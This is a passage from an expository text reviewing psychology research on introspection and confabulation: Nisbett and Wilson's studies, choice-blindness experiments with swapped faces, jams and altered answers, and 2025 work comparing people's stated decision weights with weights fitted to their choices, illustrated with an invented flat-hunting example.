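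The study of a teacher with a European accent is harder to explain away. Students watched an interview in which he came across as either warm or cold, then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent, which were essentially the same in both versions. Most of those who saw the warm version found these features attractive, and most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that their liking for him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version said instead that these features had made them like him less.

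The students were wrong to deny the influence, at least as a group, because the man's manner was the only thing the researchers had changed. But the second claim could still be partly true. A student who found the accent grating because the man was cold may then have disliked him more for the accent.

### Beliefs about what usually causes what

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people give all these answers by judging whether that kind of thing would plausibly have that kind of effect, not by remembering the mental process. A power saw could plausibly make a film less enjoyable, but few people would expect a word pair from a memory test to make them think of a detergent, or stockings to look better on the right.

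People get these beliefs mostly from their culture, which supplies explicit rules ("I stopped because the light was changing") and unspoken assumptions, such as that flowers please the recipient. They may also have noticed patterns in their own lives, such as being grumpy after a bad round of golf. When none of this helps, they look for a cause that resembles the effect in meaning. The beliefs are often true, and on this theory a report goes wrong when someone applies one to a case it does not fit.

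The theory predicts that people will be right about their reasons when the real cause is plausible and easy to bring to mind, and when there are few other plausible causes. If a stranger walks up to someone, hits him and leaves, the victim will correctly explain why he dislikes the stranger. According to Nisbett and Wilson, he reaches that answer by the same process that leads other people to wrong ones. They expect people to make errors when the cause is the order in which they saw things, their surroundings, something that failed to happen, or something small that had a large effect. Insomniacs, for example, blamed stress or anxiety for their poor sleep and overlooked an overheated bedroom.

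The theory's prediction for Ines is less clear, because the rent and the walk are both plausible reasons for her decision. Many ordinary decisions are like this. In the famous studies, the real cause was one that nobody would think of, so those studies are a poor guide to how often people are wrong about their reasons for ordinary decisions.

Nisbett and Wilson also accept that a person knows what she is attending to and sensing, and that she knows her emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. They call this access to content, and they deny that people have access to process. On their view, Ines could know that she had the rent in mind, but she couldn't observe its effect on her decision.

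### Readers and observers

If people explain their own judgments with beliefs that everyone shares, outsiders should be able to identify what influenced those judgments just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read the file of an applicant for a counselling job. They independently varied five facts: whether the applicant was described as attractive, as having superb academic results, as having spilled coffee during her interview, and as having been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each woman rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Observers who had not read the file said how facts of this kind would affect their own judgments.

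The researchers averaged the answers and correlated them across the five facts. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match in pattern, and 0 would mean no match.

| Judgment of the applicant | Readers' reports with observers' guesses | Readers' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic to clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |
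| How flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers accurately reported what affected their judgments of intelligence, where everyone knows that academic results should count. Observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other judgments, neither group's answers matched the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups must have reached their answers in the same way.

Smith and Miller draw the opposite conclusion from the same data. They argue that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests, and that reanalyzing this one gives clear evidence that people do have access to their mental processes.

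The original correlations are hard to trust, partly because each rests on only five pairs of averages, one pair for each fact. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.14 from five points is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.85 and 0.91. Averaging also removes whatever individuals know about themselves. If the spilled coffee makes ten readers like the applicant more and ten others like the applicant less by the same amount, and all twenty report this correctly, their average report is that the coffee made no difference. Observers who guess that it makes no difference will match that average exactly, even though each reader knew how the coffee had affected her and the observers did not.

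Adair and Spinner argue more broadly that similar answers from participants and observers are not sound evidence against access, since participants may remember what observers guess. Later studies also found differences between the two groups, and Newell and Shanks cite three, published between 1981 and 1989, in which people predicted their own responses better than observers could. One is by Peter White, who had already published what he called a refutation of Nisbett and Wilson in 1980. Newell and Shanks also list him among those who found serious faults in the methods of the original studies.

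Nisbett and Wilson could reasonably reply, as they did about the man at the party, that these people merely knew more facts about themselves. But if they treat wrong reports as evidence that people lack access, correct reports as evidence that people hold the right theory, and reports more accurate than the observers' as evidence that people have private facts, it is hard to see what result would count against their claim unless the observers have the same facts. This supports Smith and Miller's complaint that the position is unfalsifiable.

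### Bem and the view from outside

Nisbett and Wilson took the idea of comparing people with observers partly from Daryl Bem, whose self-perception theory dates from 1967. Gantman and colleagues summarise the theory as saying that people infer what they are like by observing their own behaviour. On this view, a woman who notices she has walked to work all month may conclude that she enjoys walking, much as a neighbour who saw her would.

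Bem's theory concerns how people learn what their attitudes and traits are, while Nisbett and Wilson's concerns how people explain what caused a response. Nisbett and Wilson are also more willing to allow that people know directly what they feel. Both theories can apply to the same behavior. Gantman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people unknowingly copied another person's choice of cracker. When the researchers asked, participants said they preferred the cracker they had eaten more of. They may have inferred the preference from their eating, as Bem would say, and then offered it as the cause because liking a food is a plausible reason for eating it.

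An experiment by Bem and McConnell shows how complete the inference can be. Students wrote essays against their own opinions, and the researchers led some of them to believe that they were doing so by choice. These students moved towards the position in their essay, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said that their opinion had been the same. Control students remembered their earlier opinions accurately.

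George Goethals and Richard Reckman found the same in 1973 with a stronger manipulation. They recorded high-school students' opinions on busing children between schools to achieve racial integration. One to two weeks later, they had a well-prepared confederate argue against the students in a discussion. Most students who had favoured busing opposed it afterwards. On average, they also recalled having opposed it from the start, even though the researchers had warned them that they would check. Nisbett and Wilson take this to show that the students were unaware of any process of change. It also matters for memory, because a student who no longer knows that he used to favour busing can hardly remember why he did.

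### Goals that people did not know they were pursuing

Later researchers tried to plant a goal instead of a stimulus, using a method called priming. They exposed people to words or images connected with a goal, such as earning money, and then gave them a task that seemed unrelated. Gantman and colleagues review experiments in which people then acted on the goal without knowing what had triggered it.

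Yoav Bar-Anan, Timothy Wilson and Ran Hassin published two of these experiments in 2010. In one, they primed romantic goals in men and let them choose between courses. The men tended to choose the course with a female instructor, whatever its topic, but said they had chosen mainly for the topic. In the other, people primed with money preferred a game that showed American presidents as they appear on banknotes to one with ordinary pictures of the same presidents. The researchers told some of them that their game was difficult and others that it was easy, but only after they had chosen. Those told it was difficult said they liked difficult games more, and people used the difficulty to explain their choice.

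Other experiments looked for explanations that people produce without being asked. Gabriele Oettingen and colleagues reported in 2006 that people primed to compete in a cooperative task felt worse afterwards than people whom the experimenter had openly told to compete. The researchers think the primed group felt worse because they had broken a norm and could not say why. Elizabeth Parks-Stamm and colleagues followed this up in 2010 with a task in which working fast amounted to competing. People who had just done another task that required speed felt less bad, apparently because they could attribute their haste to that earlier task.

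Marieke Adriaanse and colleagues (2014) had people play a video game with antisocial or neutral content, then asked them to help a fellow student with a tedious computer task for as long as they thought was enough. Those who had played the antisocial game helped less, felt worse and rated the laboratory, including its chair, lower. Their mood statistically accounted for part of the link between the game and the ratings. Gantman and colleagues interpreted the low rating as a made-up excuse, along the lines of "I stopped because the chair was uncomfortable".

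The researchers don't report anyone in the study giving that excuse, though. A person in a bad mood may dislike a chair without using it to explain anything, and the statistical result would be the same. A further experiment with dieters supports the researchers better. Some dieters ate chocolate after a word task that primed them with indulgence. Having read that demanding tasks cause sugar cravings, they later described the task as exhausting. The researchers told other dieters that the words might have affected how much they ate, and these dieters did not use the excuse. This is what we would expect if the first group used it because they had no other explanation for eating the chocolate. It also suggests that people will accept an odd cause when someone offers it to them, whereas the shoppers dismissed the idea that position had affected their choice.

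### Does priming work?

These studies show that people misexplain primed actions only if the priming worked. If it had no effect, a man who says he picked a course for its topic may be telling the truth. Gantman and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that the existence of such effects was in question and that some of the best-known priming experiments had failed to replicate. They cited a meta-analysis that found a small average effect of 0.35 standard deviations. Such an average will be too high if researchers leave failed experiments unpublished.

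There was even less evidence on the explanations themselves. According to the review, Bar-Anan's experiments were the only known set of their kind. The finding that people feel bad after unexplained behaviour had held up in experiments on helping and eating, but Adriaanse, who ran those experiments, also co-wrote the review with Oettingen and two others. The four call for large replications of everything they discuss. As of 2017, the primed-goal studies were suggestive at best.

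Two of the results do not depend on priming. People cannot have chosen the game with the banknote portraits for its difficulty, because they learned how difficult it was only afterwards. In a 2016 study, Adriaanse and colleagues used false feedback instead of priming. People ate snacks during a video, and the researchers recorded their mood. On a second day, the researchers falsely told some of them that they had eaten far more than the others. Those who considered themselves emotional eaters then remembered having felt worse before eating than other people did, although the records from the first day showed no such difference. They had adjusted their memory of the day to explain overeating that had not happened.

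### Missing an influence and lacking access

Despite these objections, the word pairs, Maier's cord and the teacher's manner all support the finding that people often fail to notice influences they don't expect to matter, and that many deny them when asked. This finding does not depend on the stockings. The experiments don't show how often this happens in daily life, because Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that their own predictions about which factors would have an effect were no more accurate than the participants' reports, which suggests that psychologists rely on much the same beliefs as everyone else.

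Nisbett and Wilson also claim that even correct reports do not come from direct awareness of one's mental processes. Their experiments do not establish this stronger claim. They concede that the studies cannot show that people could never be accurate, and that to find out, researchers would have to take steps such as interrupting people in the middle of a decision and coaching them in introspection.

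More careful questioning has changed conclusions about awareness before. In research from the 1950s, an experimenter murmured "uh huh" or "good" whenever a participant said a certain kind of word, such as a plural noun, and participants began to say more of them. Early reports held that participants were unaware of this, but later investigators questioned them at length and found that everyone who had learned the pattern could describe it. Nisbett and Wilson reply that long questioning may itself suggest the connection, which was easy to guess. The questions came after the behaviour, so the results fit both interpretations.

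Newell and Shanks go further and find little convincing evidence of unconscious influences in any area of decision-making they review. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that the strength of such evidence depends on how well awareness is measured, but argue that the review understates the evidence. In their response, *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, Shanks and Newell concede that many tests of awareness may pick up knowledge that people constructed after deciding. They add that even when people report a consideration at the moment of choice, it is hard to show that the consideration affected the choice.

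Their concession also applies to Ines, even if she gives the low rent as her reason while she is signing. In 2025, Adam Morris and colleagues approached the problem by studying many choices from each participant.

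## Experiments that swap a person's choice and ask for reasons

Experiments with hidden influences, such as the one in which students said "Tide", usually compare groups, so they seldom show that any one person's explanation is false. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports a way to catch individual errors. The researchers let people choose between two photographs, secretly handed them the one they had turned down, and asked why they had chosen it. On most of these trials people said nothing about the swap, and they usually gave a reason. The researchers called the failure to notice "choice blindness".

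### The card trick

The 120 participants looked at pairs of black-and-white photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face in each pair they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter had hidden a card showing the other face behind each photograph. He laid the photographs face down and slid the card from behind the chosen photograph across the table, covering that photograph with his sleeve. The participant picked up the card about two seconds after last seeing the faces and explained the choice.

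Each participant saw fifteen pairs of faces, and the experimenter swapped the faces in the seventh, tenth and fourteenth. He asked for reasons on these three trials and on three others where people received the face they had chosen. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some could take as long as they liked. The researchers also varied how alike the two women in each pair looked.

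People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, counting any sign that they thought something had gone wrong. They noticed no more than 27% even when they had unlimited time and the faces were dissimilar.

The researchers then interviewed everyone, first asking what they had thought of the experiment and finally revealing the trick. Anyone who now claimed to have noticed something could look through the photographs and pick out the swapped ones. Counting every correct pick, even from people who also picked unswapped photographs, brought the total detection rate to 26% at most. The result depended heavily on how hard the interviewer pressed, since the first question alone would have added only one detection.

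The detection rate could also be lower, because someone who catches one swap will watch for the next. The researchers recounted without the trials that followed each person's first detection, and the rate fell.

Before revealing the trick, the researchers described an experiment that secretly swaps people's choices and asked participants whether they would notice the swaps. Of the participants who had noticed none, 84% said they would.

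### Dark hair and a smile

Some reasons could only refer to the card in the person's hand. Johansson and colleagues give the example of someone who picks a blonde woman and then says, "because she had dark hair". Other reasons could only refer to the face the person had chosen, as when someone says "because she smiled" while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Many reasons, such as a compliment about a woman's nose, could apply to either face.

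Raters who did not know which choices were real found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the two sets of explanations. The answers were also similar in length. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of those answers. The researchers mention a "radical reading" of these results, on which confabulation is the norm even for real choices and anyone who claims a report is truthful has to argue for it.

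A year later, the group looked for subtler differences in a new set of answers. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, asked 80 people to choose between faces and encouraged some of them to talk about each choice for up to a minute. After removing the swaps that people had noticed and a few unusable recordings, they had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. The two sets sound alike. One person described the eyes of a woman they had really chosen as "radiating", and another, after a swap, saw "much more spark in her eyes".

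The researchers counted hedges such as "I suppose", pauses, laughter, pronouns, nouns, adjectives and many other features. They found two differences, both in the longer answers. People used slightly more nouns and slightly more positive adjectives when explaining a real choice. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 answers, and neither would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for making so many comparisons. The researchers used the same methods to find more than twenty differences between men's and women's answers, so the methods could detect differences in how people spoke.

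Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. They stress how alike their two sets of answers were by comparing their results with research on lying, where untrained people can barely tell true statements from false ones by the wording, and software gets only about 60–65% right. But liars and honest people arrive at their nearly identical wording in different ways. Similar wording is therefore weak evidence that people explain real and swapped choices by the same process.

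### Jam, chocolate and stolen bicycles

Hall, Johansson and colleagues tried the trick in a supermarket in 2010. Shoppers compared two jams or two teas, said which they preferred, and were then asked to try their favourite again and explain the choice. According to *Magic on the Menu*, a review of magic in food and drink, the jam came in double-ended jars, which the experimenter secretly turned over between the two tastings. Many shoppers didn't notice the switch. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) lists this study among those in which people noticed more often when the options were easier to tell apart.

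In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg altered people's answers to a survey on moral questions and reported that people's attitudes could reverse moments after they stated them. A 2013 study of political attitudes claimed to have shifted voting intentions.

Other researchers have found people much harder to fool. Grassi and colleagues report that children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of the swaps. People with strong political attitudes noticed alterations more often than people who did not care about the issue. In a 2013 study, Sauerland and colleagues altered people's answers about their own past norm-breaking, such as stealing bicycles, and people missed only 10% of the alterations. Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, point out that the experimenter in that study left the room with the questionnaires for ten minutes,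 which may have made people suspicious.

Ines would surely notice if the letting agent gave her the keys to a flat she had turned down, because she visited every flat and has to live in the one she gets. Participants had seen the strangers' faces for a few seconds and would never see those people again, so the 13% figure is a poor guide to how often people would miss a swap in a decision like hers.

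### Noticing and keeping quiet

The participants who said nothing about a swap may have noticed it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that the interviews had ruled out people being afraid to say something was odd. Many participants were surprised, and some disbelieving, when they learned about the trick. But someone who has just praised the wrong face may not want to admit having played along, and in later studies, many more people have said afterwards that they noticed. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports detection rates of about 10% at the time and over 50% afterwards in an experiment with adolescents.

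Grassi and colleagues tested for this silent noticing. They showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs on a computer and asked which of each pair had the higher rating in a photography competition. On eight trials, the computer then displayed the photograph they had not chosen, and they had to explain why they had picked it. They objected to 56% of the swaps. Afterwards, they looked at a sheet of all the pairs and identified 83% of the swaps they had not objected to, while marking very few pairs that had not been swapped.

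Ten people never mentioned a swap. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen. Most of the people who reported only some of the swaps had at first suspected that they had pressed the wrong key or that the program had a fault.

The researchers also measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. Their pupils widened more after a swap than after a real choice, even on trials where the person said nothing. An earlier study had found the same but attributed it to mental effort in people who were unaware of the swap. Pupil size cannot show which explanation is right, so the sheet of pairs is better evidence. Even with the sheet, someone might work out afterwards which picture she would have preferred and conclude that the other one must have been a swap.

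A second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white faces like those in the original study, gave weaker support. The participants identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass, and about a third of all their picks were wrong.

| Experiment | Swaps people reported at the time | Swaps they reported then or identified later |
|---|---|---|
| Faces on cards (Johansson and colleagues) | 13% | 26% at most |
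| Faces on a screen (Grassi and colleagues) | 60% | 72% |
| Colour photographs on a screen (Grassi and colleagues) | 56% | 92% |

The card-trick and computer versions of the experiment are hard to compare. People readily suspect a computer program of a fault, but they have little reason to doubt a card they have watched slide across a table. On the other hand, objecting to the card means accusing the experimenter. Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to card tricks, but they see no reason why people would notice a swap and stay silent only when using a computer.

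If some people noticed the swap but said nothing, their reasons are also harder to interpret. A person who knows that the picture is wrong and invents a reason for it is playing along, not confabulating. Some of the explanations collected in 2005 and 2006 were probably of this kind, but nobody knows how many. It is unlikely that all of them were, given how surprised many people were to hear about the trick.

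### Do people forget what they chose?

Someone who misses a swap may have forgotten her choice within seconds, or she may still remember it but not think of it when she sees the wrong card. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, tried to find out which. They asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic twenty women looked, on a scale from 1 to 10. Two seconds after each rating, the computer displayed it again, and for ten of the faces people typed a reason for the rating. Three of those ten ratings had been raised or lowered by three points.

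People noticed 107 of the 264 altered ratings, or 41%. The abstract gives 41% as the share missed, but the counts in the results show that it is the share noticed. After filling in personality questionnaires, they learned that some of their ratings had been altered, but not which or how many. They then tried to recall the rating they had originally given each of the ten faces.

When a rating had been altered, participants recalled their original rating exactly 46% of the time, the same proportion as for unaltered ratings, and gave the altered number only 3% of the time. If answers within one point are counted as matches, 85% matched the original rating and 10% the altered one. So people who had just justified a rating of 4 could often still say that they had given the face a 7.

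On average, people's recollections were 0.53 points away from their original rating when it had been altered, compared with 0.27 points when it had not. After an alteration, the average error was in the direction of the change.

People who had noticed an alteration recalled their original rating exactly in 52% of cases, compared with 43% for those who had not. Sagana and colleagues treat the two rates as equal because the difference was not statistically significant. A rough calculation that treats every trial as independent gives a range for the true difference, from 3 points higher among those who did not notice to 22 points higher among those who did. The study therefore does not rule out that memory plays a fair part in detection. People may also have rated the faces afresh instead of recalling their ratings, although the researchers argue that fresh ratings would have moved further towards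 the altered ones.

In terms of the five steps, many of these people had kept their rating but did not retrieve it when they saw the wrong number. Learning about the alterations gave them a reason to search their memory. However, the study tested only whether they remembered the number, and someone who remembers giving a face a 7 may not know why.

### Altered witness answers

Stille and colleagues found a larger effect on what people later said. They showed 54 people a four-minute film of a kidnapping and gave them twenty statements about it, such as "The older man wears glasses". People marked how far they agreed with each statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". While the participants were busy, an experimenter used hidden stickers to alter three of their answers. A second experimenter then went through ten of the statements with them, including the altered ones, and asked them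 to describe what they remembered and justify their answers.

Only eight people said they suspected that someone had tampered with their answers. But people corrected 61% of the altered answers, usually saying that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the line. So most of the time they noticed that an altered answer was not what they believed, even though very few suspected a trick. Their corrections also suggest that they were not too shy to disagree with what was on the sheet, though they blamed themselves for the mistake and not the experimenter.

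They accepted and justified the remaining 39%. Immediately afterwards, they filled in a second questionnaire about the film. With two ambiguous statements excluded, their answers had moved toward the alteration for 68% of the details on which they had accepted an altered answer. Only 19% of their answers changed for details on which their answers had not been altered.

This does not prove that justifying the false answer changed people's memory of the film. They may have accepted alterations mainly for details they had not seen clearly, and they would probably have wavered on those anyway. The researchers also counted a move from "no" to "don't know" as a change toward the altered answer, so some people may only have become less sure. Others may have wanted to stay consistent with what they had just said, a possibility Stille and colleagues partly concede. And because everyone who accepted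 an altered answer also justified it, the study cannot separate the effect of giving reasons from that of seeing the answer.

Cochran and colleagues (2016) ran two similar experiments online, so participants had no experimenter in front of them whom they might embarrass. People viewed slides of a crime, reported what they had seen, and later saw altered versions of their own reports. Stille and colleagues report that in the first experiment, people's answers changed for altered details but not for others. The measure of detection was loose, however, so it is unclear whether people had missed the alterations. In the second experiment, people picked a suspect from a line-up. Stille and colleagues report that 54% of those who did not notice that their pick had been altered chose someone else the next time. Of these, 57% switched to the person they had supposedly picked before, which is about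 three in ten of those who had missed the change. Cochran and colleagues called this "memory blindness".

Sagana and colleagues had run a similar experiment with filmed crimes, but their participants missed at most 6% of the alterations. When 37 of them returned a day later, only two picked someone different from their original choice, and neither switched to the altered choice.

The experiments with ratings and with the kidnapping film asked people different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The people who rated faces knew by the time of the memory test that some of their ratings were false. Nobody had told the people who watched the film that any of their answers were false, so they had no reason to doubt an answer that appeared to be their own. With a warning, they might have recalled the original details just as well. Researchers could test this by warning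 a random half of the viewers before the second questionnaire.

The result with the film is more worrying for someone trying to remember her reasons. Suppose someone changed Ines's old message to her sister so that it read "signed, ten minutes from work!" She might well accept it and later recall that she had wanted a short walk. But these experiments altered people's ratings, identifications and accounts of events, not their records of why they had done something. Researchers could test this by asking people for their reasons, altering what they wrote, and asking again a month later.

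### A guided interview about the choice

In "A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?" (2013), Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the swap experiment but gave some participants a guided interview about how they had made their choice. This was close to the coaching in introspection that Nisbett and Wilson had suggested. The interviewed participants detected more of the swaps than the others did.

The result shows that people can remember a choice much better than the card trick suggests, but it is weaker evidence that they know their reasons through introspection. Anyone who spends several minutes talking about a face will remember it better and be more likely to notice a swap. The interview may also have told people that the choice mattered. A fairer test would have a second group describe both faces for the same length of time without mentioning how they chose. If the guided group still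 did better, looking back at the decision would have helped them. Even then, detecting a swap shows that a person knows which face she chose, and she could still be wrong about why she chose it.

### Near-equal options and the card in the hand

People may fail to report the swaps because they hardly preferred one face to the other. In the second experiment by Grassi and colleagues, people were less likely to report a swap when the two faces had similar attractiveness ratings. In both of their experiments, people also reported fewer swaps when they had been less confident in their choice, and one participant described a choice between photographs as "a 50:50 decision". Johansson and colleagues found that people missed swaps about equally often whether or not the two women looked alike. This does not rule out weak preferences as the explanation, because two women can look very different and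 be equally attractive, and the researchers had roughly matched each pair for attractiveness.

Someone with no real preference may see the other face, decide she is just as happy with it, and explain why. She has changed her mind, which is not a failure of self-knowledge. But if she says she chose the woman for her dark hair when she had chosen a blonde, she is wrong about her earlier choice.

People may also infer what they chose from what their hand did. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people rejected the outcome they wanted, with very high confidence, when they had reached it through an incorrect action. The card trick exploits the same kind of evidence, since the card seems to come from where the person pointed. It is quite reasonable to trust that evidence over a fleeting memory of a stranger's face.

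People may also interpret the question differently from how the experimenters intend it. A participant who is holding a photograph when asked "Why did you choose her?" may say what is nice about the woman in the picture, just as Bortolotti's Swati heard a request for a good reason. If the participant mentions dark hair, that may be what she likes about the face in the photograph. A shopper who praises the jam she has just tasted may be answering in the same way.

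Johansson and colleagues could reply that people answered in much the same way, and used the past tense about as often, when they held the face they had really chosen. That suggests people may describe the card in their hand after real choices too, rather than report a remembered reason. But the description can still match the reason, since someone who chose a woman for her eyes will see those eyes again when picking up the card.

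The experimenter could take the card away before asking for a reason, so that participants could not answer by describing the face in front of them. He could also ask for a reason both before and after the swap. If a participant first said "her smile" and then "her dark hair", he would know that the second answer had replaced the first. If he asked again a week later, he could see which reason the participant remembered, and whether they had begun to remember both faces in a way that favoured the one they were given (choice-supportive misremembering).

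### From swapped choices to real ones

At least some people sincerely give reasons for a choice they never made, and they can do so within seconds and without sounding unsure. On the radical reading, they also explain their real choices this way, but that follows only if people have just one way of answering.

People could easily have two ways of explaining a choice. Someone who knows why she chose a face can give that reason, and someone who doesn't can look at the card and find something to like. After a swap, the original reason does not fit the picture, so only the second method is left. If Ines somehow came to believe that she had rented the third flat, she could no doubt list its merits. That would not show that she had made up her reason when she said she took the fourth for its low rent.

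When a person says "because she smiled" about a solemn face, her answer is evidence against the radical reading. She cannot have got the smile from the card in front of her, so she must be drawing on something she remembers from the original choice. She may remember only what the woman she chose looked like, not why she chose her.

The researchers could not measure how often people's explanations of their real choices were true. After a swap, some reasons fit only the face the person rejected, so they cannot be why she chose the other one. Without a swap, she is holding the face she chose. If she says she liked the dark hair, she may have chosen the face for that reason or noticed the hair only when she picked up the card, and the experiment cannot show which.

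## Experiments that check stated reasons against a record of the decision

Some researchers collect many choices from each person, estimate how much each feature influenced those choices, and compare the estimates with what the person says mattered. For example, if a participant in the card-trick experiment had chosen between a hundred pairs of faces, and had picked the dark-haired woman whenever the two were otherwise alike, that would be good evidence that dark hair mattered to the participant.

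### Working out the weights

Suppose Ines gives each of eight flats a rating out of ten. The flats cover every combination of low or high rent, short or long walk to work, and bright or dark rooms. The ratings below are invented and tidier than real ones would be.

| Rent | Walk | Rooms | Rating (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Short | Bright | 9 |
| Low | Short | Dark | 8 |
| Low | Long | Bright | 7 |
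| Low | Long | Dark | 6 |
| High | Short | Bright | 5 |
| High | Short | Dark | 4 |
| High | Long | Bright | 3 |
| High | Long | Dark | 2 |

The four cheap flats have an average rating of 7.5 and the four expensive ones 3.5, so a low rent adds 4 points. A short walk adds 2 points (6.5 against 4.5) and daylight adds 1 (6 against 5). These differences are her attribute weights. Subtraction works here because the features vary independently. If they didn't, a researcher would use regression, which finds the weights whose predictions come closest to her ratings.

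The researcher then asks Ines to divide ten points among the three features according to how much each one counted. If she gives 6 to rent, 3 to the walk and 1 to daylight, her answer has an almost perfect correlation of 0.997 with the fitted weights. If she gives 4 to rent, 5 to the walk and 1 to daylight, she has named the wrong feature as the most important, but the correlation is still 0.58, mainly because she knew that daylight counted least.

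Many experiments ask people to choose between two options instead of rating them. The researcher then gives each flat a value by adding up the weights of its good features, and assumes that Ines is more likely to take a flat the further its value exceeds the other's. A common formula for this is

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (value of A − value of B))),

where k measures how reliably she takes the flat with the higher value. Suppose her weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, in the same proportions as before. Flat A is cheap but dark and far away, so its value is 1. Flat B is bright and close to work but expensive, so its value is 0.75. If k is 4, she will take flat A about 73% of the time. To fit the model, a computer searches for the weights and the value of k that best account for the choices she actually made.

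### A hundred choices

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that used this method, each with 300 recruits from the United States. In two of them, people chose between imaginary rental homes described by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the other, they chose between real films described by attributes such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and had to watch the trailer for one they picked.

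Each person made ten practice choices and then 100 real ones, waiting at least seven seconds before each. The researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to report it. Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute, ticked the ones they had cared about at all, and named the one they had used most.

They also said whether each of three shortcuts described how they had chosen. With the first, Ines might always take the cheaper flat and ignore everything else. With the second, she would give equal weight to every feature she cared about, and so prefer flat B to flat A because it is better on two features out of three. With the third, she would note only which flat was better on each feature, not by how much, so a saving of £5 would count as much as a saving of £300. Some shortcuts can be combined,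 and together with the full weighted sum, which uses no shortcut, this gave six possible methods. The researchers fitted all six to each person's choices and estimated how probable each one was. When they tried the procedure on simulated choosers whose methods they knew, it identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
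|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who named the whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, compared with 15% of those choosing films. Anyone who did so could score a perfect correlation by naming that attribute, and most could name it. Excluding these people lowers the averages only slightly, as the table shows. Morris and colleagues also considered whether people might score well just by knowing which attributes they had ignored. When they used only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, the average correlations were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films. People choosing homes therefore knew a good deal about the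 relative weights of the attributes they used, while people choosing films knew less.

They were also less accurate about their method than about their weights. Across the experiments, 35–47% of people named the right method, which is well above the roughly 17% expected from guessing among six methods but still less than half. Ines might know that rent mattered most to her without knowing whether she had ever accepted a higher rent for a shorter walk.

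Accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Some of this spread is noise, because each person's correlation is based on only nine attributes. People's choice method, how well the model fitted and how well people had understood the questions together explained no more than about a quarter of the variation. People who described themselves on questionnaires as more insightful were not reliably more accurate. If that holds outside the experiment, a person's confidence that she knows her own mind is weak evidence that she is right about her reasons.

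The sample probably favoured accurate people to some extent. The researchers excluded between 16% and 22% of recruits, for reasons such as failing too many comprehension questions, admitting to paying little attention or repeatedly switching to another browser tab. These exclusions are sensible for finding out what attentive people can report, but they make the results a poor guide to what people know about choices they make while distracted.

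### Paying strangers to explain the choices

The people in these experiments might have worked out their weights by noticing what they kept choosing. To test this, Morris and colleagues ran the observer comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed, but gave observers much better information than in the 1977 study. They matched each observer with someone who had chosen homes or films. For each of the 100 pairs of options, the observer saw both options, learned which one the other person had chosen and clicked on it. The observer then answered the same questions about how that person had chosen. Observers earned more money for more accurate answers, but the original choosers had no such bonus.

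The choosers still did better than the observers. Their average correlation was 0.17 higher with homes and 0.25 higher with films, so the observers averaged about 0.63 and 0.32. Choosers were also 24–35% more likely to name the whole method correctly.

For homes, observers reached a correlation of 0.63 by watching, which is better than many people achieved about themselves in older experiments. The choosers' 0.80 therefore cannot all count as evidence of introspective access. The evidence for access is the gap between choosers and observers, which was wider for films, where people were less accurate about themselves.

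Private facts could explain the gap, as they could for Nisbett and Wilson's man at the party. Ines may remember turning down flats, or have a theory about herself ("I'm someone who would hate a small home") that no observer shares. Morris and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Choosing from a table of attributes is also unlike choosing a real home or film, so memories of past choices would probably help little. Finally, observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the chooser. This last finding is weak evidence, because two women of the same age and background can want different things from a flat.

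The choosers may also have known their plans. Someone who faces a hundred similar choices is likely to settle on a policy, such as "go for the biggest one". She can report the policy because she adopted it, even if she never observed how her preferences became choices. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their own plans better than observers do, so they could accept much of this result. But if many choices work this way, people know a good deal more about why they act than the famous experiments suggest.

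Morris and colleagues suggest separating these explanations by changing how people choose in an unexpected way, for instance with subtle visual cues, and testing whether they can report the change. People's plans and theories about themselves would not help them do this. The researchers have not shown that people would pass such a test, and the experiments with hidden influences suggest that many would fail.

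### What decision scientists expected

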